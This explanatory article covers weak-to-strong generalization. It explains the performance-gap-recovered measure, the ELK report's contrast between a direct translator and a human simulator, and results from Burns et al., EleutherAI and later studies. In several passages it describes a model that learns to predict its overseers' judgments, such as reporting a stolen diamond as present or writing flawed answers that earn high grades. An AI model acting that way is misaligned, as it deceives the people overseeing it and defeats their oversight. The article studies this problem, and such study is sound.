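# Drawing Out a Model's Latent Capabilities with Weak Supervision, and Telling Them from Copied Errors

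## Drawing out what a model knows with imperfect labels

Weak-to-strong generalization is the tendency of a capable AI model, after training on labels from a less capable supervisor, to score higher than that supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) named the effect and introduced a standard experiment for studying it. The effect matters to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Developers shape today's models partly by having people judge the outputs, and people will misjudge more of those outputs as models take on harder work. If a model already has better information than its judges, training on their judgments might draw that information out, but it might also train the model to repeat their mistakes.

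### Pretraining, fine-tuning and labels

A large language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining. Developers adjust its parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its outputs) so that it more accurately predicts each next word in a vast body of text. Nobody has to label the text by hand, because the correct next word is already there. Predicting such varied text well draws on grammar, facts, the conventions of programming languages and much else, so the model learns these during training.

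Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset for a narrower purpose. Each example pairs an input with a label, the answer that the model should give. On a yes-or-no task the label can be hard (1 for safe, 0 for unsafe) or soft, a probability such as 0.7 that also records how sure the labeller was. The usual training objective is to minimise cross-entropy, which for a label y and a model output p is

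−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

With a soft label of 0.7, the loss is smallest when p is 0.7, whether or not the label is right.

Fine-tuning can raise a model's score in two ways. The examples may teach the model something new, or they may elicit a latent capability. A latent capability is something the pretrained model could already do, or information it already held, that did not show in its default answers. Such capabilities are a known problem for people who test models. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have found them in many cases, sometimes long after a model's release.

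Eliciting a capability can look much like teaching one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a latent capability and an absent one can give the same score before fine-tuning, and that accuracy can rise with more data in either case. They propose measuring, in bits, how much predictive structure the model takes from the data. Before each training step, they count the bits the current model would need to encode the next label, which is few if the model expected that label and many if it did not. They then add up these counts and subtract the bits the finished model would need for the same number of fresh examples. Suppose a model starts by guessing on a yes-or-no task, so that each label takes one bit to encode, and ends up nearly certain and correct. If it needed ten labels to get there, the difference is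 about ten bits, and if it went on guessing for ten thousand labels, about ten thousand. We would expect a small difference if the capability was mostly in place before training.

Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning often works this way. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and the same model after full fine-tuning, and that training a few thousand to tens of thousands can recover 95%. Such a small number of parameters can hold little new knowledge, so presumably much of the gain came from what the model already knew.

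The line between eliciting a capability and creating one is not sharp. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, base it on what a pretrained model can practically produce under a finite budget of sampling, search and training. On their account, training that takes a correct answer from once in a thousand attempts to every attempt is elicitation, while training that brings an answer within reach for the first time is creation. A larger budget moves the line, and a higher score alone does not show whether training elicited a capability or created it.

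A weak supervisor's labels are a poor way to teach a model a skill that the supervisor lacks, but they might still be enough to indicate which of the model's existing skills the task requires.

### Three rules that fit the same labels

Suppose a company wants a model that tells safe programs from dangerous ones. Reviewers label several thousand programs as safe or unsafe, and the company fine-tunes a strong pretrained model on those labels. The reviewers are reliable on short scripts, but they are partly guessing on a million-line program, since the danger may arise only when two distant parts of the code interact and no reviewer has followed both. The model may be able to follow both, because it saw a great deal of code in pretraining.

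Burns and colleagues motivate their work with a case like this. They offer the intuition that a model able to write complicated code should also be able to tell whether the code does what the user asked, so the reviewers need only elicit that judgment. The situation has since become less hypothetical. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) starts by observing that models already generate vast amounts of code, and that if they come to write millions of lines that people cannot parse, it could become very hard to tell whether they act as intended.

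After fine-tuning on the reviewers' marks, the model could be following any of at least three rules. It could apply the intended concept and mark a program safe when the program is safe. It could predict the supervisor and mark a program safe when the reviewers would say so. Or it could rely on a spurious feature, a property that happened to correlate with the marks in the training data, such as whether the programmer commented the code well. The invented examples below show how little the labels may help distinguish these rules.

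| Program | Is it safe? | Would the reviewers call it safe? | Is it well commented? | Training label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Short script that sorts a list | Yes | Yes | Yes | Safe |
| B. Short script that emails saved passwords to a stranger | No | No | No | Unsafe |
| C. Small calculator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Safe |
| D. Short script that wipes the disk | No | No | No | Unsafe |
| E. Short, harmless script without comments | Yes | Yes | No | None |
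| F. Million-line program with a hidden flaw | No | Yes | Yes | None |

Each rule reproduces all four training labels, so they all have the same training loss. They give different answers only on E, where the rule that goes by comments is wrong, and on F, where only the intended concept gives the right answer.

The problem gets worse if the training set includes F, because the reviewers mark it safe. Predicting the reviewers' labels now fits all five labels, and so does going by comments. The intended concept, which the company wants the model to learn, fits only four and so has the highest loss.

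These errors are systematic. The reviewers would make the same mistake on the next program like F, so a model can learn to anticipate it. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* compares the model to a student tested by a less intelligent teacher. The student may learn to write answers that earn high grades while knowing they are flawed. Training on ratings instead of labels does not remove the problem. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, observe that a model trained to imitate people may reproduce their errors, and that one trained to produce text that people rate highly may output errors that the raters cannot detect.

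### The direct translator and the human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, named two of these rules before the experiments began. It describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, in which an AI system operates the machinery that protects a diamond. A predictor takes a camera's current view and a planned sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show afterwards. The system then carries out plans whose forecasts look good to people.

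A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera also produces a good-looking forecast. But to make that forecast correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the swap or the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a second output, a reporter, that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People would train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, hoping that it also answers honestly in harder ones.

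The report describes two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator puts the predictor's information about the room into human terms. The human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the same video and actions. They agree whenever a person could tell what happened. When the system steals the diamond in a way no person could detect, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is there.

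If every human answer in the training data is correct, both reporters have the same loss. Which one emerges then depends on the training procedure's inductive bias, its tendency to favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. If the answers contain mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it copies them.

Christiano and colleagues spend most of the report assuming perfect answers, because they regard mistakes in the data as the easier problem. One could, for instance, penalise the reporter only where a person is confident that its answer is wrong, and have an AI critic point out how the person may be mistaken. One could also use a learner that needs less data. They estimate that if 10,000 examples are enough to train the honest reporter, training can tolerate any error rate significantly below 1 in 10,000. Labels in weak-to-strong experiments are far less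 accurate, since the supervisor may be wrong a third of the time.

Better data alone may not solve this problem either. The report discusses having a trusted operator tamper with the vault on purpose and then label the outcome, which would expose a reporter that merely simulates an onlooker. But a reporter could pass this test by simulating the most thorough onlooker possible, one who checks for every trick a person might think of, and it would still miss any others.

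The report rejects a training method on the basis of one plausible case in which it fails, so it does not establish how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator. The contrast between a human simulator and a model that reports what it knows also requires questions whose answers don't depend on the supervisor's opinion, so the report considers only plain questions like the one about the diamond. When the task is to learn someone's taste in music, predicting what that person would say is the goal.

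### An experiment with three models

To find out what ordinary training does, an experimenter needs a task on which the supervisor is often wrong but the correct labels (the ground truth) are known. Burns and colleagues set this up by using a small model in place of the human reviewers. Their procedure has three steps.

1. They fine-tune a small pretrained model on ground truth. This is the weak supervisor. It then labels a fresh set of examples and gets some of them wrong.
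2. They fine-tune a much more capable pretrained model on the weak supervisor's labels. This is the strong student.
3. They fine-tune another copy of the capable model on ground truth. The score that this copy reaches is the strong ceiling.

They then score all three models against ground truth on a test set. The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. The tasks were 22 text-classification datasets (with soft labels from the supervisor), chess puzzles, and predicting which of several chatbot responses people preferred. The students almost always beat their supervisors, but the margin varied widely by task.

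To compare results across tasks, they report the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student score − supervisor score) / (strong ceiling − supervisor score)

Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60%, the strong student 72% and the strong ceiling 80%. The student has gained 12 of a possible 20 points, so the PGR is 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

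A student that predicted its supervisor's labels perfectly would match its supervisor's score, for a PGR of 0. A student would reach a PGR of 1 if it applied the intended concept as well as the capable model can. A student that relied on a spurious feature could score almost anything, including less than its supervisor, which would make its PGR negative. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reports a PGR of −10.76% for one baseline method on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, with the small model GPT-2 as supervisor.

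PGR can mislead in two ways. First, it divides by the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, so when that gap is narrow, a little noise in the scores can look like a large success or failure. A one-point gain gives a PGR of 0.5 if the gap is two points, but 0.05 if it is twenty. Second, the ceiling may be too high. Burns and colleagues intend it to represent everything the strong model knows about the task, but training on correct labels may teach the model new things as well as elicit what it already knows. To the extent that it teaches, the ceiling overstates the model's latent knowledge, and the PGR understates how much of that knowledge the weak labels drew out.

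Anthropic reused this three-model design and the same measure in April 2026, with small openly available models in place of the GPT-4 family.

### Imitation saliency and pretraining leakage

A small model supervising a large one is only an analogy for people supervising a model more capable than themselves. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* describes two ways the analogy may fail, both of which would probably make the experimental results too optimistic.

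Imitation saliency concerns how easy it is for the student to copy its supervisor. A concept is salient in a model when it is easy to read from the model's internal representations. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, particularly if they learn from human text as current models do, so training may easily find the human simulator, a rule that predicts what a person would say. The students in the experiment had no comparable preparation for predicting a smaller language model's mistakes, and they may have avoided imitation partly because it was hard for them. "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" proposes checking this with closer analogues, such as having third-grade children supervise the strongest available models.

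Pretraining leakage means that the student's pretraining text already contains many examples of people doing the test tasks well. Simple science questions much like those in SciQ, one of the 22 datasets, very probably appear there in some form. A student that has seen good answers to similar questions may need only a hint to produce them. Knowledge that no person has written down would have to come from another source, such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and may be harder to elicit.

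The 2023 paper includes a small test of this second point. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled pictures for a student built on DINO, a method for learning from images without labels. The student was much more accurate than AlexNet, although it had seen no classification labels in pretraining. Weak labels can therefore draw out a capability even when the model saw no worked answers in pretraining, at least for recognising objects in pictures, a task that people do easily and can check.

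## What plain fine-tuning on weak labels recovers

The simplest way to use a weak supervisor's labels is to train the strong student on them with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, as if they were all correct. Burns and colleagues call this naive fine-tuning and use it as the baseline for every other method they try. It is also of interest in its own right because developers who train models on human judgments usually do much the same thing.

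In the 2023 experiments the baseline worked fairly well on language tasks, unevenly on chess and poorly on predicting which chatbot responses people prefer.

### Language tasks, chess and preferences in 2023

All the models in these experiments were base models, which have only been pretrained. They had the same general architecture and pretraining data as GPT-4. A "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a small model from this family, not GPT-2 itself.

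The 22 language datasets cover ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and other subjects. Burns and colleagues turned each into a yes-or-no task. A multiple-choice question, for instance, became several examples, each pairing the question with one candidate answer for the model to judge right or wrong. They balanced the classes so that guessing would score 50%. They trained the supervisor on half of each dataset with correct labels, then used it to label the other half for the student.

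PGR was above 20% even when the student had many orders of magnitude more pretraining compute than its supervisor. It rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student, and was often above 50% for the largest students. The ceiling also rises with student size, so here the share recovered grew even as the gap widened.

These figures are medians, and results varied a good deal between datasets. The paper is also not entirely consistent about the widest gap between supervisor and student. Its introduction puts the typical recovery at about half when a GPT-2-level model supervises GPT-4, but a later section gives a median of about 25% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. The paper uses the lower figure as the starting point for its auxiliary confidence loss, and that figure seems safer to quote for an extreme gap. Overfitting by the researchers is less of a worry, because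 they tuned their methods on smaller models and eight of the datasets, and held back the full GPT-4 model and the remaining datasets.

In the chess task, the model has to write the best first move in a puzzle from lichess.org, given the moves that led to the position, rather than answer yes or no. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles and labelled another 50,000 for the student, and a further 5,000 were used for testing. With the smallest supervisors, PGR was close to zero, and students of every size scored about the same. With a supervisor not much smaller than the student, PGR could exceed 40%. For any given supervisor, though, PGR fell as the student grew, the opposite of what happened on language tasks. Some students of very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

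The third task was reward modelling, which means predicting which of two responses a person would prefer. Developers use these predictions to train chatbots by reinforcement learning. The ground truth labels were human comparisons that OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT's reward models. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when supervisor and student were fairly close in size. If the supervisor scored 60% and the ceiling were 80%, a PGR of 10% would put the student at 62%.

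Reward modelling gave the weakest result, and it is the task nearest to how developers align models in practice. Burns and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning from human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They measured only the reward model's accuracy and didn't train a chatbot against it. They list as an open question why reward modelling went so much worse than the language tasks.

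Pretraining leakage may be part of the reason why the language tasks went better, but it can't be the whole story. The pretraining data also included chess games by players with a rating of 1800 or more, and chess PGR was still near zero with the weakest supervisors. (The games did record the moves that people played, which are not always the best ones.)

### Crossing a large gap in small steps

On chess, small capability gaps between supervisor and student gave much better results than large ones. This suggests putting intermediate models between the two. Alignment researchers had long discussed this idea under the name bootstrapping. People align a model slightly more capable than themselves, that model helps them align a more capable one, and so on.

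In the chess version, the weakest model labels puzzles for a somewhat larger model. After training on those labels, the larger model labels a new set of 50,000 puzzles for the next larger model. Burns and colleagues used two intermediate sizes, so there are three rounds of training, the last of which trains the largest model.

Some invented numbers show why this could help. If the supervisor solves 40% of puzzles, the largest student's ceiling is 70% and a single jump has a PGR of 0.1, the student reaches 43%. With two intermediate models, whose ceilings are 50% and 60%, and a PGR of 0.4 at each smaller step, the first student reaches 44%, the second about 50% and the largest about 58%. This calculation assumes that a student's labels are as useful as those of an equally accurate model that learned from correct answers, which need not be true.

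Bootstrapping improved PGR on chess, especially for the larger students. Accuracy kept rising with student size, where previously it had levelled off. In preliminary tests, bootstrapping brought only small improvements on language tasks and none in reward modelling. The paper describes this as unsurprising, because PGR had not fallen there as the gap widened. On this evidence, bootstrapping helps when PGR falls over large gaps but does little when PGR is low for some other reason.

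### Reading the task's text first

A different procedure helped with reward modelling. It aims to make the relevant concept more salient in the student before the student sees any weak labels. Earlier research had found that a language model trained on online reviews comes to represent sentiment prominently, even without sentiment labels. Training on conversations might similarly make response quality more salient.

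Burns and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned the student to predict the next word, as in pretraining, on the conversations and candidate responses in the ChatGPT data. They left out the human preferences, so the student trained on the worst-ranked responses as well as the best. They then fine-tuned it on the weak labels as before.

This extra step, called unsupervised or generative fine-tuning, raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points. It also improved models trained on correct labels, so the comparison used a new ceiling that had gone through the same step. Using the old ceiling would have overstated the gain.

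The student may still have learned what a good response looks like from the responses themselves, since people or stronger models wrote some of them. The authors suggest using only responses from weaker models, but left this for future work. The procedure also left reward modelling far below the ceiling. PGR was only about 30 to 40% even when they also used correct labels to choose when to stop training, which a real weak supervisor could not do.

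### Pictures without class labels

The test in which AlexNet labels pictures for DINO models bears more directly on pretraining leakage. Burns and colleagues used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into classes. They froze DINO's parameters and trained only a linear probe on top, using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 pictures, then tested it on 10,000 others. They did this with two students, one built on a ResNet-50 and the other on a more accurate ViT-B/8.

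| | DINO ResNet-50 | DINO ViT-B/8 |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, the weak supervisor | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| Student with AlexNet's labels | 60.7% | 64.2% |
| Same model with correct labels | 63.7% | 74.9% |
| PGR | 57.8% | 41.5% |

The ViT-B/8 student gained more over its supervisor (7.6 points against 4.1) but had the lower PGR because its ceiling is much higher. So a lower PGR does not always mean the weak labels helped less.

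Because only the probe was trainable, the weak labels could not change how DINO represented the pictures. The features that let the probe separate the classes better than AlexNet must already have been in those representations, which makes this a fairly clean case of elicitation. The result also shows that a PGR of around 50% is possible without labelled examples in pretraining, but it does not measure how much such examples inflate the results on language tasks. Measuring that would require language tasks whose answers are known to be missing from the pretraining text.

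### EleutherAI's replication

Outside researchers could not repeat the 2023 experiments exactly, because the preference data are proprietary and OpenAI had not released the base models. In 2024 the research group EleutherAI ran the three-model design with public models. Alibaba's Qwen1.5 0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, supervised Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion.

They used 25 datasets, made up of the language datasets from the original experiments and a few additions. On four, the supervisor, the student and the ceiling were all nearly perfect, which left no gap to recover. PGR was positive on the other 21.

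The size of these PGRs is hard to compare with the 2023 figures for two reasons. First, EleutherAI scored the models by ROC AUC instead of accuracy. ROC AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. It depends only on ranking, so a student that ranks examples well but sets the threshold between yes and no in the wrong place loses accuracy but not AUC. Second, EleutherAI's standard run included the auxiliary confidence loss, so it was not strictly plain fine-tuning. This probably matters little here, since EleutherAI did not find that loss convincingly better than ordinary cross-entropy.

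The 2023 language models all came from one family and shared a pretraining dataset, so the effect on language tasks might have depended on that. The replication settles this doubt because it used Qwen and Llama models, which come from different developers. But the compute gap between supervisor and student was much smaller. By EleutherAI's rough rule that compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, a student with sixteen times its supervisor's parameters has about 250 times the compute. This gap is between two and three orders of magnitude, compared with seven across the GPT-4 family.

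EleutherAI also tried several changes to the training procedure, and none helped consistently. They suggest that plain training may already elicit nearly all of the strong model's knowledge of these tasks. A handful of failed methods is weak evidence for this, and they add that larger models may behave differently.

### Classification since 2025

Later experiments with newer open models match the 2023 pattern on ordinary classification. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, followed the original protocol on the science-question dataset SciQ, using a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model as the supervisor. Plain fine-tuning recovered 56.5% of the gap for a 7-billion-parameter student and 49.5% for a 14-billion-parameter student.

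Selecting the training examples more carefully raised both figures by about ten points. This is some evidence against EleutherAI's suggestion, at least for these models, because plain fine-tuning had not recovered all of their latent capability.

Recovery seems to be lower under distribution shift, when the test data differ in kind from the training data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports a PGR of about 11% for a Llama pair and 30% for a Qwen pair on text classification with such a shift. The gaps were only about four points, so the students beat their supervisors by 0.4 and 1.4 points. This matters because the experiments stand for a situation in which people would label the cases they can handle and hope that the model does well on others.

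### Reasoning in several steps

Most of the 2023 tasks required a single judgment. On a math problem, the weak supervisor can write a full solution, and the student then trains on the text of the solution as well as the answer. Shi and colleagues tried this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. They used off-the-shelf chat models as supervisors, without first fine-tuning them on correct labels. The table lists their results with the classification results above. The rows marked "shifted" come from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*.

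| Task | Supervisor and student | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Qwen 1.8B, 7B | 83.8% | 87.3% | 90.0% | 56.5% |
| SciQ | Qwen 1.8B, 14B | 83.8% | 88.6% | 93.5% | 49.5% |
| Text classification, shifted | Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2% | 68.6% | 72.2% | 10.9% |
| Text classification, shifted | Qwen2.5 0.5B, 7B | 66.3% | 67.7% | 70.8% | 30.4% |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B, 70B | 74.8% | 75.2% | 80.4% | 7.2% |
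| GSM8K | DeepSeek 7B, 67B | 48.4% | 62.4% | 75.7% | 51.4% |
| MATH | Llama 3 8B, 70B | 23.8% | 27.2% | 33.2% | 36.2% |
| MATH | DeepSeek 7B, 67B | 11.4% | 16.8% | 19.6% | 65.9% |

Three of the four mathematics results fall in the range that Burns and colleagues found on language tasks. The exception is Llama on GSM8K, where the student beat its supervisor by about 5 of 1,319 test problems, which could easily be chance. The MATH figures are also rough because that test had 500 problems. The gap between the DeepSeek supervisor and the ceiling is 41 problems, so one problem changes PGR by more than two points.

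The ceilings may also be too low. When Shi and colleagues trained the same students on a selection of model-written solutions, some scored above the ceiling, and the best reached a PGR of about 127%. Training on the dataset's correct solutions evidently does not bring out everything the model can do on these tasks, so a PGR of 50% may mean that the student shows less than half of what it is capable of.

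They also tested whether the written-out steps matter. When the supervisor gave only final answers on GSM8K, the student scored 13.6%, slightly below the supervisor's 14.6%, against a ceiling of 30.9%. They think the steps let the student learn how to break a problem down and recognise which parts of a solution are right. That may be right, but the supervisor was also much less accurate without steps. Its accuracy was about 75% with steps and only about 15% without them, and labels that poor might be useless in any format.

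### Better than the teacher, worse than before

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, report recovering much more, close to 94% of the gain from reinforcement learning, with a far smaller model as teacher. The students were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, trained on long worked solutions by smaller Qwen2.5 models that had already learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

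The measure has the same form as PGR, but its ceiling is the student's own score after reinforcement learning. The results for the 7-billion-parameter student on MATH were as follows.

| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student, all solutions | Student, correct solutions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 32.2% | 52.0% | 69.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 59.0% | 71.2% | 79.0% |

The ceiling was 80.2%. For the 94% figure in the bottom right cell, Yuan and colleagues kept only the solutions that ended in the correct answer. This filtering requires knowing the correct answers, so it is not weak supervision alone. With all the solutions, right and wrong, the student of the same teacher recovered 57.5%, again close to the early results on language tasks.

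When trained on all of the smaller teacher's solutions, the student beat that teacher by almost 20 points and recovered 41% of the gap. But it had scored 60.2% before any fine-tuning, so the training lowered its score by 8 points. It also got worse on two other sets of competition problems, though it improved on a fourth benchmark, MinervaMath, from 13.6% to 26.8%.

PGR can't detect this kind of loss because its formula leaves out the student's starting score. A student that starts out better than its supervisor can forget a lot and still have a positive PGR. The chess students that did worse than the same model without fine-tuning were an early sign of this problem. So a positive PGR is evidence that the student did more than copy its supervisor, but not, by itself, that the weak labels elicited anything.

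### Preferences and rewards since 2025

Reward modelling was the worst case in 2023, but at least one later result, in mathematics rather than conversation, is more encouraging. *DuaShepherd* (2025) describes a 72-billion-parameter reward model that scores the steps of a mathematical solution and was trained on labels made by multiplying the scores of two weaker reward models. When choosing the best of several solutions to MATH problems, the large model was correct 56.2% of the time, against 49.8% for the method that produced its labels. On ProcessBench, a test of finding mistakes in solutions, it scored 67.5%, against 63.0% for the labelling method.

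No model was trained on correct labels to serve as a ceiling, so PGR can't be calculated for these results, and a gain of six points might be a large or a small part of what was possible. Judging whether a proof step is valid is also a more definite task than predicting which of two chatbot replies someone will prefer. The result therefore does little to overturn the 10% figure for human preferences.

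*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) studies the next stage, training a model to write better responses using preference signals from a weaker one. It uses its own method instead of plain fine-tuning, but its findings on model size resemble those from chess. A 7-billion-parameter student improved more with a supervisor of its own size than with one of 1.5 billion parameters. The paper attributes this to the narrower gap between student and supervisor, but a larger supervisor is also a better one, and the comparison does not separate the two explanations.

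Researchers are still studying the shortfall that Burns and colleagues found in 2023. *Trust Functions* (2026) attributes this loss of performance to errors in the weak labels. It proposes a second model that predicts which weak labels are reliable, and training this model requires a small set of correct labels.

In all these experiments the weak supervisor was another model, so the PGRs above are not estimates of what human labels would recover.

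## How the supervisor's errors shape what the student learns

PGR depends on how often the supervisor and the student are right, but not on which questions they get wrong. Two equally accurate supervisors can still produce very different students. A student can learn its supervisor's mistakes along with the task if they follow a pattern. Random mistakes have no pattern to learn, so a student trained on them may end up much more accurate than its labels.

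### Corrected mistakes and new mistakes

An obvious way to look for copying is to measure agreement, the share of test questions on which student and supervisor give the same answer. On a yes-or-no task, agreement determines accuracy exactly, provided we split it in two. Let w be the supervisor's accuracy, A the student's agreement with the supervisor on questions the supervisor gets right, and B its agreement on questions the supervisor gets wrong. Where the supervisor is right, the student is right if it agrees. Where the supervisor is wrong, the student is right if it disagrees, since there is only one other answer. So

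student accuracy = w·A + (1 − w)·(1 − B)

total agreement = w·A + (1 − w)·B

Subtracting w from the student's accuracy gives its gain over the supervisor:

gain = (1 − w)·(1 − B) − w·(1 − A)

This is the share of questions on which the student corrects the supervisor, minus the share on which it makes a mistake the supervisor did not make.

Suppose the supervisor's accuracy is 0.70 and the strong ceiling is 0.90. The two invented students below agree with the supervisor equally often.

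| | Student that mostly departs from wrong labels | Student that departs from labels at random |
|---|---|---|
| A, agreement where the supervisor is right | 0.92 | 0.809 |
| B, agreement where the supervisor is wrong | 0.55 | 0.809 |
| Total agreement | 0.809 | 0.809 |
| Accuracy | 0.779 | 0.624 |
| PGR | 0.395 | −0.382 |

The student in the left column corrects the supervisor on 13.5% of all questions and makes new mistakes on 5.6%. The student in the right column changes 19.1% of the supervisor's answers without regard to whether they were right, which introduces more errors than it fixes because most of those answers were right. With this supervisor and this level of agreement, a student's accuracy could be anywhere from 0.509 to 0.891, so total agreement alone is a nearly useless measure of what the student learned.

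B is more informative, but a high B does not prove copying either, because some questions are hard for both models. Suppose the ceiling model, which never saw a weak label, is wrong on 10% of questions, and the supervisor gets all of those wrong too. The ceiling model then agrees with a third of the supervisor's mistakes, a B of about 0.33, without having copied any. A student's B of 0.55 would suggest copying compared with that baseline, but not if the ceiling model's B were also 0.55.

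On tasks with more than two possible answers, the formula gives only an upper limit on the student's accuracy, because the student can reject the supervisor's wrong answer and choose another wrong one, such as a different bad move in chess.

### Larger students repeat fewer mistakes

In 2023, Burns and colleagues measured how often students agreed with their supervisors. With plain fine-tuning, agreement was high on every task and at every model size, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Agreement on correct answers can't exceed that accuracy, so in those cases the student must have shared some of the supervisor's mistakes. The researchers take this as a sign that the students were imitating errors.

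Larger students also agreed with the supervisor less often than smaller students did, especially on the questions the supervisor got wrong. This surprised the researchers, because all the students had trained to reproduce the weak labels, without early stopping, and the larger ones had more capacity to do so. The trend held when the researchers measured cross-entropy instead of accuracy. Machine learning researchers call this inverse scaling, because larger models do worse at what the training objective rewards.

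Their explanation is that pretrained models may have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data. Earlier work on knowledge distillation (training one model to reproduce another's outputs) had similarly found that models were surprisingly bad at matching other models' predictions, even when they had enough capacity.

There is a simpler explanation that the trend can't rule out. On a yes-or-no task, agreeing with fewer of the supervisor's mistakes is the same thing as answering more of those questions correctly. A larger student knows more, so we would expect B to fall with size even if the tendency to imitate stayed constant. Comparing each student's B with that of its own ceiling model would help to separate the two. (The auxiliary confidence loss also lowers agreement, mostly on the supervisor's mistakes.)

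Because of the concern about imitation saliency, Burns and colleagues also constructed labels with errors that were easier or harder to imitate.

### Same accuracy, different mistakes

The simplest of these tests used linear probes trained on a mid-sized model's internal representations of SciQ questions. Each supervisor was a probe that used only the first part of the representation, such as the first 300 features, and the student was a probe that used all of it. A linear probe can ignore a feature by giving it a weight of zero, so the student could reproduce any of the supervisors perfectly.

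The supervisors trained on 10,000 correctly labelled questions and then labelled 13,000 others. The students were barely more accurate than their supervisors, and they agreed with their supervisors much more often than the supervisors were correct.

Burns and colleagues then substituted labels that were correct just as often but wrong at random. This time the students were substantially more accurate than the labels. For example, if the correct answer to 100 similar questions is yes and 30% of the labels are wrong at random, about 70 labels are still yes, so yes remains the best prediction for every question. With enough data, random errors cancel out, but not errors that a supervisor makes on every question of some recognisable kind.

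A third version used labels from the supervisor with 300 features, with some of them flipped at random. The students roughly matched the accuracy this supervisor had before the flips, so they removed the added noise but kept the supervisor's own mistakes. A student can therefore beat a supervisor that makes random errors just by learning the labels it would give without them, which requires no knowledge the supervisor lacks.

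The next set of tests used several of the language datasets. Starting from correct labels, Burns and colleagues flipped as many as a real weak model got wrong, and chose which to flip in five ways:

- at random
- the longest inputs, counted in characters
- the shortest inputs
- the inputs on which the ceiling model was least sure of its answer
- the inputs on which the ceiling model was most confidently correct

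They compared these with the real weak model's labels. All six sets were equally accurate, yet PGR differed wildly between them.

Input length is easy to detect, so a student trained on labels that are wrong for the longest inputs can learn to answer correctly except when the input is long. This behavior fits every label and leaves the student no better than its supervisor. The two sets based on the ceiling model's confidence instead vary how much the student knows about the questions with wrong labels. The student probably knows little that contradicts a wrong label when the ceiling model is unsure, but when the ceiling model is confidently correct, the wrong labels contradict what the student is likely to know best.

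The kind of error also changed the course of training. Students trained on a real weak model's labels often generalised well at first, then began to learn its errors. Students learned the errors much faster when the longest inputs were the mislabelled ones. When the errors were random, they often kept improving throughout training.

According to the paper, errors that give good results, such as random ones, are trivial to pick but very unlike the errors people would make when supervising a more capable model. Human errors are probably a mixture of random and systematic ones, since a tired code reviewer's slips may be close to random even if their blind spots are not.

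### Writing the weak label into the prompt

In their most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made the weak labels trivial to imitate. They added "I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect" to the end of every input, depending on the weak label, and then asked for the model's own answer. A student could fit the labels perfectly by copying "correct" or "incorrect" from the input.

With the sentence added, PGR on the same tasks fell from about 0.2 to an average of 0.002 (± 0.003). With the auxiliary confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046 (± 0.108), although that loss still gave some improvement on several tasks.

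The added sentence made another rule easy to follow, and the student followed that rule despite knowing as much about the tasks as before. So having the relevant knowledge is not enough for weak-to-strong generalization, and the worry about imitation saliency has some experimental support. But the test is much cruder than the situation it represents. A future model would have to work out from the input what a person would say about it, which is harder than reading that answer in an added sentence. The experiment doesn't show how good at this a model must be before PGR starts to fall.

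### Supervisors that err differently from the student

Developers can often choose between supervisors, so it would be useful to predict which one will help. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how similar the supervisor's mistakes are to the student's before training. A supervisor that has knowledge the student lacks can provide labels that add information, even when its overall accuracy is modest.

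Raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Their measure, called CAPA, corrects for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

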